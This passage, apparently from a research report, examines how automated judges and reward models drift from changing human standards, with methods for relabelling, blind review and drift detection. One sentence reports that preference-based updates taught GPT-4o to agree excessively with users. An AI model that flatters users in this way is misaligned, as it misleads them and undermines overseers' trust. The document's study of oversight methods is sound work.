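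The direction of label changes helps to distinguish a new standard from noise. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labelled a stylistic habit in research papers and were shown some items twice without being told. One kept 61 of 80 labels and the other kept 67 of 80, so 20% of the labels changed overall. A stricter standard would have moved most of them in one direction, but the first annotator changed three items to "annoying" and four away from it, while the second changed two to "annoying" and none away from it. The second annotator did label more items annoying in a batch done on a different day (10.0% against 5.6%), so a person's threshold can apparently move between sessions even when the rules stay the same.

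Agreement between people also depends on when they work. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, had three people label the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language. Agreement was 0.98 on Cohen's κ, a similar scale to α, when they labelled a tweet within a minute of one another, and 0.65 when more than a day separated them. Norms don't change enough in a day to explain that gap. The 0.98 may be the odd figure, since it is suspiciously high for this kind of task and could mean that people were conferring. The three Persian labellers in *ParsHate* reached 0.69 on whether a tweet was hateful, which is probably a better guide to ordinary agreement.

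Researchers who relabel data with an automated scoring service to measure changes in norms may instead be measuring updates to the service. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes work by Pozzobon in which scores from Perspective, a widely used toxicity-scoring service, varied so much between evaluation periods that the ranking of the models being scored changed.

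Researchers who design methods for overseers that change over time lack long-run measurements, so they have to simulate the change. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) simulates labellers of hateful tweets whose accuracy either falls at a steady rate, or rises as they warm up and then falls as they tire. These simulations show people getting worse at applying a standard, which is a different problem from people adopting a new standard.

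### Risk scores in criminal justice

Many American courts use risk assessment tools, which score a defendant's chance of missing a court date or being arrested again before trial. In *Danger Ahead*, Koepke and Robinson call these scores "zombie predictions" when the tool was trained on data from before a bail reform. For instance, if a court starts sending text reminders, more defendants turn up, but a tool trained on earlier records still estimates their chance of missing court without a reminder.

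The main example is Colorado, which revised its tool in October 2012 and passed a sweeping bail reform in May 2013. The table shows the share of released defendants who missed a court date.

| Risk group | Projected by the tool | Denver 2013 | Denver 2014 | Mesa County 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 5% | 7% | 5% | 7% |
| 2 | 15% | 11% | 14% | 9% |
| 3 | 23% | 16% | 16% | 13% |
| 4 (highest) | 49% | 20% | 23% | 15% |

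The projections were about right for the lowest-risk defendants but more than double the actual rate for the highest-risk. Denver's figures for new offences showed the same pattern, with a rate of 18–20% in the highest-risk group against a projected 42%.

The reform can't be the whole explanation. In 2012, before the reform, the tool placed 49% of Denver defendants in the top two groups, while its designers had expected 31%, so Denver already differed from the designers' data. Judges may also have kept the most worrying defendants in jail, which would make those released a safer group and is an example of the selective-labels problem. Reminders alone are unlikely to have been enough. The best text messages in a New York experiment cut missed court dates by 26%, which would lower a 49% rate of missed court dates to only about 36%.

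The evidence from a national tool, the Public Safety Assessment, is more mixed. Its developers built it using nearly 750,000 cases from more than 300 jurisdictions. When they checked it on new data, they found that it had overestimated how many people in the highest-risk group would miss a court date (40% projected, 30% actual), but its projection for new criminal activity was close (55% projected, 52% actual). Koepke and Robinson's comparisons show that old tools can be badly wrong after a reform, but not how much of the error the reform caused.

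In *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement* (2023), Montana, Nagin and colleagues used a better design for studying the effect of time. They followed 1,057 people from a representative sample of Chicago children. They trained models on those born between 1979 and 1988 to predict arrest between the ages of 17 and 24, then applied the models to those born in the mid-1990s. According to Harvard University's *How social change brings bias to predictive models used in criminal justice*, the older group grew up with high crime rates and the war on drugs, while the younger group grew up as crime fell and policing changed.

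For the older group, predicted and actual arrest rates matched almost perfectly. For the younger group, a simple model with a few classic risk factors overpredicted arrest by about 89%, and a fuller model with 35 factors overpredicted it by about 56%. The overprediction appeared in every racial group. Adding earlier arrests to the models reduced it but did not eliminate it, and leaving out drug arrests made almost no difference.

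The models' ranking of people worsened less than their probabilities did. The usual measure of ranking is the AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen person who was later arrested higher than a randomly chosen person who was not. It fell from 0.726 to 0.669 for the simple model and from 0.730 to 0.712 for the fuller one. Tracking only the AUC would have missed most of the damage. A learned judge would fail in the same way if overseers became more tolerant of every kind of post without changing which posts they considered worse than others. It would still rank posts correctly but block too many.

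Lowering all the predicted probabilities would not have been enough in Chicago. When the researchers trained new models on the younger group, the old and new models agreed, on average, on only 53% of the people in the riskiest quarter. Having a caregiver who was a first-generation immigrant predicted fewer arrests in the older group and more in the younger one. Montana and colleagues recommend frequent updates and note that New York City used one pretrial tool from 2003 to 2020 without updating it.

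Risk tools predict events, but a learned judge predicts verdicts, and its overseers can change which verdict is right in an afternoon. A defendant either comes to court or doesn't, whatever anyone thinks of the rules, and crime rates take years to change. Arrest is in between, because a police officer decides whether to make one. An earlier analysis of the Chicago data, which Montana and colleagues cite, attributed the difference between generations about equally to changes in criminal behaviour and changes in enforcement. Only the changes in enforcement resemble a change of standard, so the 56–89% can't serve as a decay rate for a learned judge.

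### Decay rates by type of rule

| What the model predicts | Time gap | Loss | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected comments, German newspaper (Justen and colleagues) | 7 months | 6–18 F1 points | Mostly pandemic vocabulary |
| Hate speech, Italian tweets (Florio and others) | 6 months of tests | 23–28 F1 points | Not separated |
| Hate speech, Persian tweets, one guideline (Bokaei and colleagues) | About 7 years, backwards | About 11 F1 points | Language and topics |
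| Missed court dates, Colorado's top risk group (Koepke and Robinson) | 1–2 years | 49% projected, 15–23% actual | Reform, location and selection |
| Arrest, Chicago (Montana and colleagues) | 6–17 years between births | Overprediction of 56–89% | Behaviour and policing |

For abusive language alone, classifiers lost an average of about an eighth of a point a month on the Persian data and between four and five points a month on the Italian data. These averages can also hide changes in the rate of loss. The German classifier lost under two points between November and January and nearly twelve in the next two months, so a team that projected from the January figure would have greatly underestimated the loss by March.

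When a written rule is edited, a judge loses accuracy all at once on the day the edit takes effect, so there is no decay rate to measure. No measured rate is known for new readings of an unchanged text or for gradual shifts in social norms. New Zealand's surveys measured a change in public tolerance of strong language over four years, but not how many rulings on particular broadcasts would now come out differently. The same gap exists for reward models and for judges that approve the actions of AI agents. To measure a decay rate for these, for instance to decide how often to check its judge, a company would have to set aside a sample of cases now and have its overseers label them again later.

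## Deciding what the new standard is and measuring the change

Before relabelling old cases, a company has to decide which people count as the overseers. The people who wrote a rule know what they meant by it, but expert labellers have applied it to far more cases. Ordinary reviewers make most of the decisions that users experience, and in some fields the rule refers to what the public thinks. These groups can disagree, and a learned judge can copy only one standard at a time.

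### Whose decisions count

*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes the hierarchy Pinterest uses to decide what its standard is. Policy experts are at the top because they write the policy and have the final say on what it means. Below them are subject-matter experts, whose labels make up the company's reference set, and then experienced reviewers known as leads, who oversee the large workforce at the bottom. Labels become cheaper and less trustworthy further down the hierarchy.

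Under this arrangement, reviewers count as wrong whenever they differ from the experts. Pinterest measures how often labellers agree with one another (reliability) and how well they match the reference set (correctness). When reliability is high and correctness is low, Tian and colleagues conclude that the reviewers probably share a misunderstanding of the policy and may need retraining. That is a sensible first guess, but the same pattern would appear if reviewers had settled on a good new reading that the experts hadn't yet considered. An organisation that wants its reviewers' practice to shape the rules needs a way to bring such cases to the people who write the policy.

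Experts disagree with one another too. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) collected 1,050 ratings from each of three experts, two senior communications professors and a junior scholar. They mostly agreed, but the paper calls their remaining disagreements reasonable and warns against treating expert labels as ground truth. It uses the median of the three ratings as its reference.

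In content moderation, one person usually decides each case, so disagreement between moderators stays hidden and the recorded verdict depends partly on who was on duty. *Venire* (2024) describes a system for Reddit that predicts which cases moderators would disagree about and sends those to several people.

The public has the strongest claim to decide the new standard where a rule refers to public attitudes, as in New Zealand broadcasting. But a survey about a swear word can't settle whether a particular programme broke the rules, so the broadcasting authority still has to decide that.

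### Telling a new standard from other changes in labels

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten people who had worked on labelling projects. They trace problems with labels to error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the identity of the labeller. These can look alike in the data but need different remedies. A team whose rules change also has to consider that labels may differ because the right verdict has changed. High agreement can't settle the question, because labellers can misread a rule in the same way.

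Mistakes are easy to recognise when the right answer can't change. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* uses a set of image labels in which people were 94.9% accurate on average. For 18 of the people, accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of a session. The right answers stayed the same, so those people were making more mistakes. A moderation team doesn't have fixed answers, but when a reviewer's verdict changes, it can ask the reviewer to reconsider the case with more time. If the reviewer returns to the earlier verdict, the change was probably a slip.

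A single new annotator can shift labels substantially. In the third round of labelling for *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator marked 66.7% of items as stigmatising, while the two returning annotators marked 30.0% and 24.7%. If the new annotator had replaced one of the others, the average rate of positive labels would have risen from about 27% to between 46% and 48%, and someone looking only at the totals might have inferred that the standard had tightened. Because all three labelled the same items, it was clear that the difference came from the new annotator.

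Pressure on overseers is harder to distinguish from a change of mind. *Power Echoes* (2026) notes in its review of earlier research that heavy workloads impair moderators' attention and judgment, and that moderators may focus too much on some kinds of content and become less sensitive to others. Pressure can also come from managers, advertisers or governments. If it leads the people in charge to rewrite a rule, the result is a new standard, even if a bad one. But if it only makes reviewers reluctant to apply the existing rule, the standard is unchanged and the judge should not follow the reviewers.

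Meta reported a rise in measured prevalence for the third quarter of 2025 and attributed it largely to improved training and workflows for reviewers. The training may have taught reviewers to apply the existing rules properly, which would mean the old labels were mistakes. Or it may have taught them a stricter reading of the rules, which would mean the old labels were right when reviewers gave them. The word "improve" suggests the first, although a company might well describe a stricter reading as an improvement too. A judge trained on the old labels needs the same correction in both cases, but a count of how often the standard changes should include only the second.

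One way to check for a shift is to mix old items into current work without telling the reviewers. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate the same idea twice, typically about three weeks apart, among other AI-generated research ideas. The average rating rose by 0.44 on a ten-point scale, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01, so the rise may be due to chance. Individual ratings varied so much that one person's score would have to move by about 4.4 points to count as a real change. The weight researchers gave to originality, clarity and other criteria stayed stable.

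Zhang and colleagues also tuned an AI evaluator to the first round of ratings and used it to pick ideas for the second. Its picks seemed better, but the gain disappeared once the researchers corrected for the shift in ratings of the repeated idea. That shift was itself uncertain, so the tuning may still have helped, but the experiment shows how easily slightly more generous raters can be mistaken for a better model.

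### Reviewers who see the judge's verdict

Many organisations ask people to check a model's verdicts and then use their answers to update the model. This works badly if people tend to repeat the verdict they are checking, because their answers then partly reproduce the model's old standard while appearing to be current human judgments.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured this effect with 410 crowdworkers. In the main experiment, five people chose topic labels for each of 200 quotations from New York community conversations about health and vaccines. Some worked unaided, and others saw labels suggested by GPT-4.

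| | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between GPT-4's labels and the majority's | 40% | 81–87% |
| Overlap when all five people had to agree | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's average F1, scored against the majority | 47 | 79 |

The model was the same in both columns, so the 32-point rise in its F1 came entirely from the people grading it. Telling the graders that the suggestions came from an AI did not prevent the effect. They felt more confident but worked no faster. Their use of one label, for people who based their vaccine decisions on data, rose from 4 times to 19, enough to change what an analyst would conclude about the community.

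Assuming the suggestions never discouraged anyone from choosing a label they would have chosen anyway, people accepted 68–78% of the GPT-4 labels that an unaided majority would have left out. If reviewers deferred to an outdated judge at the same rate, they would correct only about 650 to 950 of the 3,000 stale judgments in the earlier example. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that crowdworkers may be easier to sway than policy experts. Choosing topics is also a different task from enforcing rules. But a reviewer with a long queue has a good reason to accept a plausible answer too.

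Adding more reviewers doesn't solve the problem. If they all see the same suggestion, they agree with one another more often, which raises the usual measures of reliability. A second model isn't an independent check either. Llama had an F1 of 62 against GPT-4's labels, but only 44 against labels from unaided people.

The remedy is blind labelling, in which reviewers decide before they see the judge's verdict. The screen should also hide the judge's confidence and any earlier human label. Reviewers can often guess the verdict from the queue a case arrives in, so it helps to put cases the judge approved and cases it blocked in the same queue.

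Reviewers still need the full rules when they work without seeing the automated judge's outputs. In a study for *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026), eight annotators worked this way, and the results differed greatly from those of an earlier study. But the annotators had only brief instructions, while the judge had detailed scoring levels with examples. The annotators' agreement with one another was also low (a Krippendorff's α of 0.144). Some of the difference between the two studies may therefore come from the instructions.

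### Criteria that change during grading

Even people who work blind may not know their own standard until they apply it. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), by Shankar and colleagues, named this problem criteria drift. In the study, nine participants used a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's output. For the sample task, the model extracted the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets, and the participants graded some of the results as good or bad.

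Participants' criteria changed in two ways as they graded. They wanted to add criteria when they saw kinds of bad output they hadn't foreseen, and they reinterpreted existing ones. Two participants at first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often the model did this, both wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Another participant, unsure how to treat hashtags, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

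The move from "all" to "most" could be a sensible correction of a rule that was too strict, or it could mean that people were lowering their standard to fit what the model produced, which is a subtler kind of contaminated anchor. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises the same question about domain experts and lay users who revised their criteria after reading outputs. It presents the revisions as more worrying in experts, who had already set criteria based on their knowledge, than in lay users, who may need to see outputs to work out what they want.

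Overseers who start relabelling as soon as they draft a new rule are therefore likely to judge their first hundred outputs by a slightly different standard from their last hundred. They can reduce the problem by trying the draft on a small batch and settling the wording before labelling the full set. They also need to be allowed to give grades that conflict with their earlier ones. One of the nine participants twice gave an output a bad grade just to stay consistent with earlier grades. An expert who does that while relabelling a reference set will carry part of the old standard into the new labels.

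### How quickly a judge should follow

If the overseers really have changed their standard, the argument for updating the judge immediately is that its authority comes only from them. People who accept its verdicts do so because the overseers would have given the same ones. After a rule changes, every judgment under the old rule enforces something that nobody in charge still supports. Deliberately delaying the update also gives the engineers who maintain the judge a power over the rules that they were never meant to have.

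However, overseers make mistakes, and they can be captured by interest groups or flooded with misleading complaints by organised users. A judge that copies every change immediately will also copy the changes that result from these problems. Zhang and colleagues mention a case in which updates based on preference data taught GPT-4o to agree excessively with users, and the developers then overcorrected.

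Research on value lock-in, the lasting entrenchment of a society's present values and beliefs, complicates both positions. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) worry that AI systems learn the moral errors of their time and reinforce them in users. They trained 18 language models on texts from the 13th to the 21st century to stand in for the people of each century. One test measures how closely an algorithm follows changing values, and another measures how well it predicts later ones. A third simulates people and an AI system influencing each other.

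In their view, following is only a minimum, because a system that merely follows tends to reinforce the status quo. This is a reason to avoid delay, but it also implies that even a perfectly up-to-date judge isn't enough. Anticipating changes has problems too. *ProgressGym* measures progress by closeness to the values of later centuries, which assumes that values have improved over time. Long trends can also reverse, as New Zealand's did on strong language. And a judge that enforced a rule its overseers had not yet adopted would have even less authority than an outdated one.

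Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model the influence in both directions. An AI system and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person takes measurements and reports a belief to the AI, which combines the reports and broadcasts the result. People treat the broadcast as independent evidence, although it already contains their own earlier reports, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI then learns from their inflated confidence. Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives to each person's belief and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the AI's. The group fails to converge on the truth if

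(N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂ > 1

With 100 people and one AI, two weights of just over 0.1 are enough.

The real-world evidence is weaker. The researchers analysed about 838,000 ChatGPT conversations and found that the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages turned downward after new GPT versions came out. But over the whole period, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5-turbo users. The researchers call this evidence early-stage. Their model also assumes that there is a true value to find, which is doubtful for a rule about offensive jokes.

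In this model, the danger comes from how much people and the AI rely on each other, and delaying the AI's updates wouldn't by itself change that reliance. Blind labelling addresses the cause more directly because it brings λ₂, the weight reviewers give the AI's judgments, close to zero while they decide a case. It can't remove what reviewers have absorbed from years of seeing the judge's decisions, so the criticism that alignment methods treat human feedback as a "non-influenceable oracle" still partly applies.

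Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how often changes are mistaken and how much harm they do. Suppose a company can wait for a fixed period, during which it would catch any mistaken change. Let q be the chance that the change is sound, h_s the harm from stale judgments during the wait, and h_m the harm from enforcing a mistaken change for the same time. Waiting is better when

(1 − q) · h_m > q · h_s

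If 95% of changes are sound, holding one back reduces expected harm only if a mistaken change would do more than 19 times as much harm as continuing with stale judgments. Few edits to a spam policy would meet that test, but permission for AI agents to delete backups might.

On this reasoning, when the people with authority over a rule issue a dated decision, a judge should normally follow it at once, but only after a pause if the change permits something irreversible. A shift that appears only in reviewers' labels has a lower q, because error, new staff or pressure may have caused it. The company should ask the rule's authors about such a shift before changing the judge.

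### Pinterest's procedure

Pinterest has a procedure for the simplest case, in which policy experts issue a new written rule. The company keeps a permanent copy of every policy version and ties each label to the version the labeller used. When a new version arrives, subject-matter experts relabel the existing reference set under it. Tian and colleagues call the difference between the old and new labels the "policy delta" and diagram how items move from one to the other. Policy teams can therefore see the effect of an edit before anyone changes a reviewer's instructions or a model's prompt.

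Because the items stay the same, changes in traffic can't affect the comparison. A fall in agreement on live cases is harder to interpret. *PromptOps* (2026) uses the term "judge drift" for any such loss of agreement between a fixed judge and the intended human policy, whether the policy, the users or the mix of cases has changed.

Pinterest then tests every judge against the new labels alone. The candidates include single reviewers, majorities of three reviewers, and language models with various prompts. On the company's reference set for adult content, GPT-5 with one prompt was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than a single reviewer. It caught 13.5 points more of the violations but wrongly flagged 16.5 points more of the acceptable items, so the choice depends on which error does more harm.

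In a hypothetical example, experts relabel a reference set of 1,000 items. Under the old rules, they had allowed 600 and marked 400 as violations.

| | New label: allowed | New label: violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old label: allowed | 555 | 45 | 600 |
| Old label: violation | 10 | 390 | 400 |
| Total | 565 | 435 | 1,000 |

The edit tightened the rule for 45 items and loosened it for 10. A judge that reproduces the old labels perfectly now scores 94.5%.

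Gains on changed rules can hide a judge's decline on rules that are still valid. Tian and colleagues say that a test on the new labels is enough to detect such a decline because overall performance would fall, but it can rise instead. Suppose an updated judge now gets all 55 changed items right but makes 40 new mistakes among the 945 unchanged ones. Its overall score rises to 96%, although its accuracy on the unchanged items has dropped from 100% to 95.8%. The team can still detect the problem with the new labels if it reports the two groups separately, which it can do because it kept the old labels.

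### From the reference set to live traffic

In the table, 5.5% of the items are changed cases, but that is not the share of traffic that the edit affects. Violations make up 40% of this reference set and far less of what users post. Suppose the old rules allowed 98% of real traffic. The edit reversed 45 of the 600 allowed items (7.5%) and 10 of the 400 violations (2.5%), so the estimated share of changed cases is

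P(C) = 0.98 × 7.5% + 0.02 × 2.5% = 7.4%

Of 100,000 posts in traffic, 7,350 are newly forbidden and 50 are newly allowed, a ratio of 147 to 1, while the table has between four and five tightened items for every loosened one.

Violations would rise from 2,000 to 9,300 per 100,000 posts, which is suspiciously large for one edit. This is probably because the reference set contains too many edge cases. Pinterest deliberately oversamples these, along with rare content, because they better test whether a judge understands the policy. But edge cases are also where a change of wording is most likely to reverse a verdict. Weighting by the old label corrects the balance between allowed posts and violations, but still treats the 600 allowed items as typical of all allowed posts.

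Suppose 300 of those 600 posts are edge cases, which make up only 5% of allowed posts in real traffic, and 42 of the 45 reversals are among them. The edit then reversed 14% of edge cases and 1% of ordinary posts. The reversal rate for all allowed posts in real traffic is 0.05 × 14% + 0.95 × 1%, or 1.65%, and the estimated share of changed cases drops from 7.4% to about 1.7%.

More than half of that lower figure depends on three reversals among 300 ordinary items, and the true rate for such items could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%. The team would learn more from labelling another thousand ordinary posts than from adding edge cases. If it records each item's selection probability, it can weight the item by one divided by that probability. This gives a Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* uses to estimate recall from a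 sample with uneven coverage.

### Measuring noise by relabelling under the old rules

Some of the 55 reversals may be labelling noise unrelated to the edit. On the hidden repeats in *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree* (2026), a single annotator gave the same rating only 54.2% of the time, though 86.1% of the repeat ratings were within one point of the first. Policy experts making a yes-or-no decision should be more consistent, but a team has to measure by how much.

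It can do this by having experts label part of the reference set again under the old rules. Tian and colleagues describe no such step at Pinterest. Suppose the experts in the made-up example relabel 200 of the allowed items under the old rules and now call six of them violations. That is a 3% rate of disagreement with no change in the rules. The earlier formula for disagreement, D = d + c(1 − 2d), can be rearranged to give the share of verdicts that the new standard really reversed:

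c = (D − d) / (1 − 2d) = (7.5% − 3%) / (1 − 0.06) ≈ 4.8%

Suppose they also relabel 200 of the old violations under the old rules, and five (2.5%) are labeled allowed. That is the same rate as under the new rules, so noise alone could explain all ten apparent loosenings. Both corrections together lower the estimated share of changed cases from 7.4% to about 4.7%, before any adjustment for edge cases. Noise matters even more for ordinary posts. If 1% of them also flip under the old rules, the edit may not have affected any of the three that changed.

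Current labels made under the old rules also help separate the causes of a change. Their differences from the original labels reflect noise, new staff, new training or an unwritten change in how people read the rule. Apart from noise, their differences from current labels made under the new rules reflect the edit. If Meta had asked its newly trained reviewers to relabel an earlier quarter's samples, it could have estimated how much of the rise in prevalence came from the training.

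For a fair comparison, the team should assign experts to the old or new rules at random, hide the earlier labels from them, and shuffle the items. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* notes that when items appear in random order, a drift in someone's threshold affects the labels of every group alike, so it distorts comparisons between groups less than it distorts absolute rates. Experts who have already learned the new rules may struggle to apply the old ones faithfully, so the best time to collect old-rule labels is just before training experts on the new rules.

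## Detecting changes that nobody announced

Relabelling a reference set works when a company knows that a rule has changed. When social norms shift or reviewers come to interpret a rule differently, there is no announcement to prompt relabelling, so the company has to notice the change in its data. Some detectors check whether the judge disagrees with fresh human labels more often than before. Others compare recent cases with older ones and need no labels.

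### Watching for a rise in disagreement

A widely used detector of the first kind, the drift detection method (DDM), comes from *Learning with Drift Detection*, by Gama, Medas and colleagues. It reads labelled cases one at a time and tracks the model's error rate. For a learned judge, an error is a disagreement with the overseers. After the i-th case, DDM does the following:

1. It computes p_i, the share of the i cases on which judge and overseers disagreed, and the standard deviation s_i = √(p_i(1 − p_i)/i).
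2. If p_i + s_i is the lowest sum so far, it stores the two values as p_min and s_min.
3. It gives a warning if p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 2·s_min.
4. It declares drift if p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 3·s_min.

The method needs more than 30 cases, because it relies on a normal approximation. If the error rate falls back after a warning, the method treats the warning as a false alarm. If it declares drift, it trains a new model on the cases since the warning.

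Suppose a judge has disagreed with its overseers on 4% of 1,000 labelled cases. Then s_min is about 0.62 percentage points, and DDM declares drift when p_i + s_i reaches 5.86%. If disagreement on new cases rises to 7%, DDM issues a warning after roughly 280 new labels and declares drift after roughly 800. If the judge had instead disagreed on 4% of 10,000 cases, declaring drift would take about 1,500 new labels, because the running average would include more of the older cases.

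Gama, Medas and colleagues tested DDM on artificial data with known changes. On one dataset, a neural network's final error rate was 48.9% without detection and 1.9% with it, though a simpler perceptron gained little on most of the datasets. DDM raised no alarm on census data from a single point in time. But these tests supplied the right answer straight after every prediction, whereas a company that labels 20 cases a day would wait 40 days for 800 labels.

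The Page-Hinkley test subtracts the average so far and a small allowance from each result, adds up the differences, and raises an alarm when the total rises far enough above its lowest point. Like DDM, it needs very little memory.

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, forgets old results when they stop being relevant. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed it so that users don't have to guess how fast the world changes, and they prove limits on its rates of false alarms and missed changes. It works as follows:

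1. It keeps a window W of recent results, with 1 for a disagreement and 0 for an agreement.
2. It splits the window into an older part W₀ and a newer part W₁, at various points, and compares the average of each part.
3. It calculates how large a difference chance could produce: ε = √((1/(2m)) · ln(4|W|/δ)). Here |W| is the number of results in the window, m is the harmonic mean of the lengths of the two parts, and δ sets the tolerance for false alarms.
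4. If the averages differ by more than ε, it concludes that the rate has changed and drops the older part.

This is the formula in the survey by Gama and colleagues, which gives 0.2 as the default for δ. With that setting and two parts of equal length, each part needs about 7,000 labels before a rise from 4% to 7% exceeds ε. The formula requires this many labels because it assumes only that results lie between 0 and 1. A rule that accounted for how rare disagreements are would need fewer.

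No detector performs best on all data. Khan and Sadaoui compared 15 methods that retrain or adjust a classifier as the data changes. Among those that track the classifier's errors the way a factory tracks faults on a production line, one based on Fisher's exact test did best on abrupt changes in artificial data but worst on two real datasets.

### Comparing cases without labels

The Discriminative Drift Detector (D3) trains a classifier to tell recent cases from older ones. If the classifier succeeds, the cases must have changed. Other input detectors compare the two groups directly with a statistical test.

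A change in the rules alone doesn't alter the cases or the judge's scores, so none of these detectors can pick it up. D3's classifier would do no better than guessing, with an AUC of about 0.5, however many posts it received.

Input detectors also raise alarms unrelated to the rules. An election or a football tournament changes what people post, which would be enough to set off D3.

### Why disagreement can rise under unchanged rules

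A detector that watches disagreement can also mistake new cases for new rules. In an invented example, a judge disagrees with overseers on 2% of routine actions and 22% of unusual ones. When unusual actions make up 10% of the total, overall disagreement is

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 22% = 4%

If their share grows to 25%, it becomes

0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 22% = 7%

A shift in the mix of actions can raise the judge's error rate as much as a rule change that reverses 3% of verdicts, even when the overseers have changed nothing and the judge is as accurate on each kind of action as before. DDM and ADWIN would register the same rise in both cases. A shift in the other direction can hide a real change.

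Hinder and colleagues call the connection between a model's losses and real drift vague and heavily dependent on the type of model and the setting. A judge's error rate can even fall after a rule change, if the judge was already wrong under the old rule about most of the cases whose correct answer changed.

A team can report the disagreement rate separately for each kind of action. If the overall rate rises while the rate for each kind holds steady, the rise comes from a change in the mix of actions. This works only if the team has sorted actions into the right kinds, and an unfamiliar action may not fit any of them.

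*A Neighbor-Searching Discrepancy-based Drift Detection Scheme for Learning Evolving Data* (Gu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that uses labels to detect movement in the boundary between two classes. It searches outwards through a region near the boundary and compares how many old and new cases of one class it finds there. For k₁ old cases and k₂ new ones, from samples of equal size, the statistic is the probability that a Beta(k₁, k₂) variable falls below 0.5. Ten old and ten new cases give 0.5, while fifteen old and five new give about 0.01, a sign that the class has retreated. For a judge, a retreat of the "blocked" class would mean that the standard has loosened, and an advance would mean that it has tightened. An error rate alone doesn't show the direction of the change. The method assumes a gap between the two classes, but there may be none where overseers often disagree.

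### Measuring changes in cases and rules separately

Oda (2026), in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, offers a more general way to tell the two apart. It starts with two equally large batches of cases with human labels, one old and one new. Let X be a case, Y its label and Z the batch it came from. Information theory splits the total difference between the batches exactly:

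I(Z; X, Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y | X)

The covariate term, I(Z; X), measures how much information the case (X) alone gives about which batch (Z) it came from. The functional term, I(Z; Y | X), measures how much the label (Y) adds once the case is known. The label adds nothing if the overseers' standard hasn't changed. But if they used to label cryptocurrency advertisements "spam" and no longer do, an advertisement with that label probably comes from the old batch.

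To estimate the terms, Oda trains two classifiers to guess the batch, one from the case alone and one from the case and its label. Each is tested on cases it wasn't trained on and gets a penalty of −ln(q) per case, where q is the probability it gave to the correct batch. Pure guessing costs ln 2, or about 0.693. Then

covariate term = ln 2 − average penalty of the case-only classifier

functional term = average penalty of the case-only classifier − average penalty of the case-and-label classifier

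The true functional term is zero whenever the standard is unchanged, however much the cases differ between batches. If both batches have the same mix of cases and overseers never contradict themselves, the term divided by ln 2 equals the share of changed cases, P(C). In the running example, a change that reverses 3% of verdicts produces a functional term of about 0.021.

Noisy labels make the measured change smaller. If overseers used to block a kind of post 90% of the time and now block it 10% of the time, those posts contribute only about 53% of what they would if overseers had gone from always blocking them to never blocking them. The calculation uses the overseers' labels, not the judge's verdicts, so it can detect a change even on cases the judge was already getting wrong.

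Oda tested the method on 202 pairs of datasets, some artificial and others built from records of electricity prices and forest cover. The method perfectly distinguished changes in the rule from changes in the cases, with an AUC of 1.0. An older approach, which trains a model on each batch and then swaps the models, performed worse because a model makes more mistakes on unfamiliar cases. In one test where the rule did not change, the older approach's score rose from 0.001 to 0.346 as the two sets of cases became less alike, while Oda's functional estimate stayed within 0.002 of zero.

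The experiment closest to an unannounced rule change swapped the labels of two easily confused types of forest in a region that held 22% of the cases. The input monitors read exactly zero, but the functional term detected the swap at nine standard deviations.

However, a change to 22% of cases is large. On photographs labelled by many people, the method detected deliberate corruption of 10% of the labels at 3.3 standard deviations, but differences between real groups of labellers, such as fast and slow ones, were too small for it to detect. Gradual shifts in a review team's habits may well be just as small.

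The two terms also can't add up to more than ln 2. If the cases have changed so much that the case-only classifier nearly always guesses the batch correctly, the functional term has to be small, so a low value is inconclusive. Oda recommends deferring the decision in that situation.

The estimate can also give false signals. The measured functional term can exceed the true one by at most ε₁, the extra penalty that the case-only classifier incurs by falling short of the best possible one. In a stress test, a simple classifier produced a false signal of 0.0237, slightly more than the 0.021 expected from the running example's real change. A more flexible classifier removed it. The estimate also needs many labels. Oda's tests of sample size used 1,000 to 12,000 cases per batch to find a change affecting 30% of cases. For a change affecting a few per cent of cases, the estimate looks better suited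 to a yearly comparison of large labelled sets than to a small weekly audit.

### Monitors for particular harms

*DriftGuard* addresses changes that a single overall drift score misses. It combines separate monitors for toxic comments, each of which compares a new batch with a reference batch:

- the overall distribution of short character sequences
- the rate and average score of attacks on people's identity, according to human annotations
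- the model's average uncertainty
- the average toxicity score and the share of comments that the model calls toxic
- the share of all comments that are toxic but that the model misses

An alarm from any one monitor triggers an update. The test on Civil Comments shows why this helps. The overall score was 0.0775, far below its alarm level of 0.30. But identity attacks rose by 3.25 percentage points and missed toxic comments by 1.23, both well above their alarm levels of 0.5 points. The model's uncertainty and average toxicity score barely moved, so monitoring its outputs would also have missed the change.

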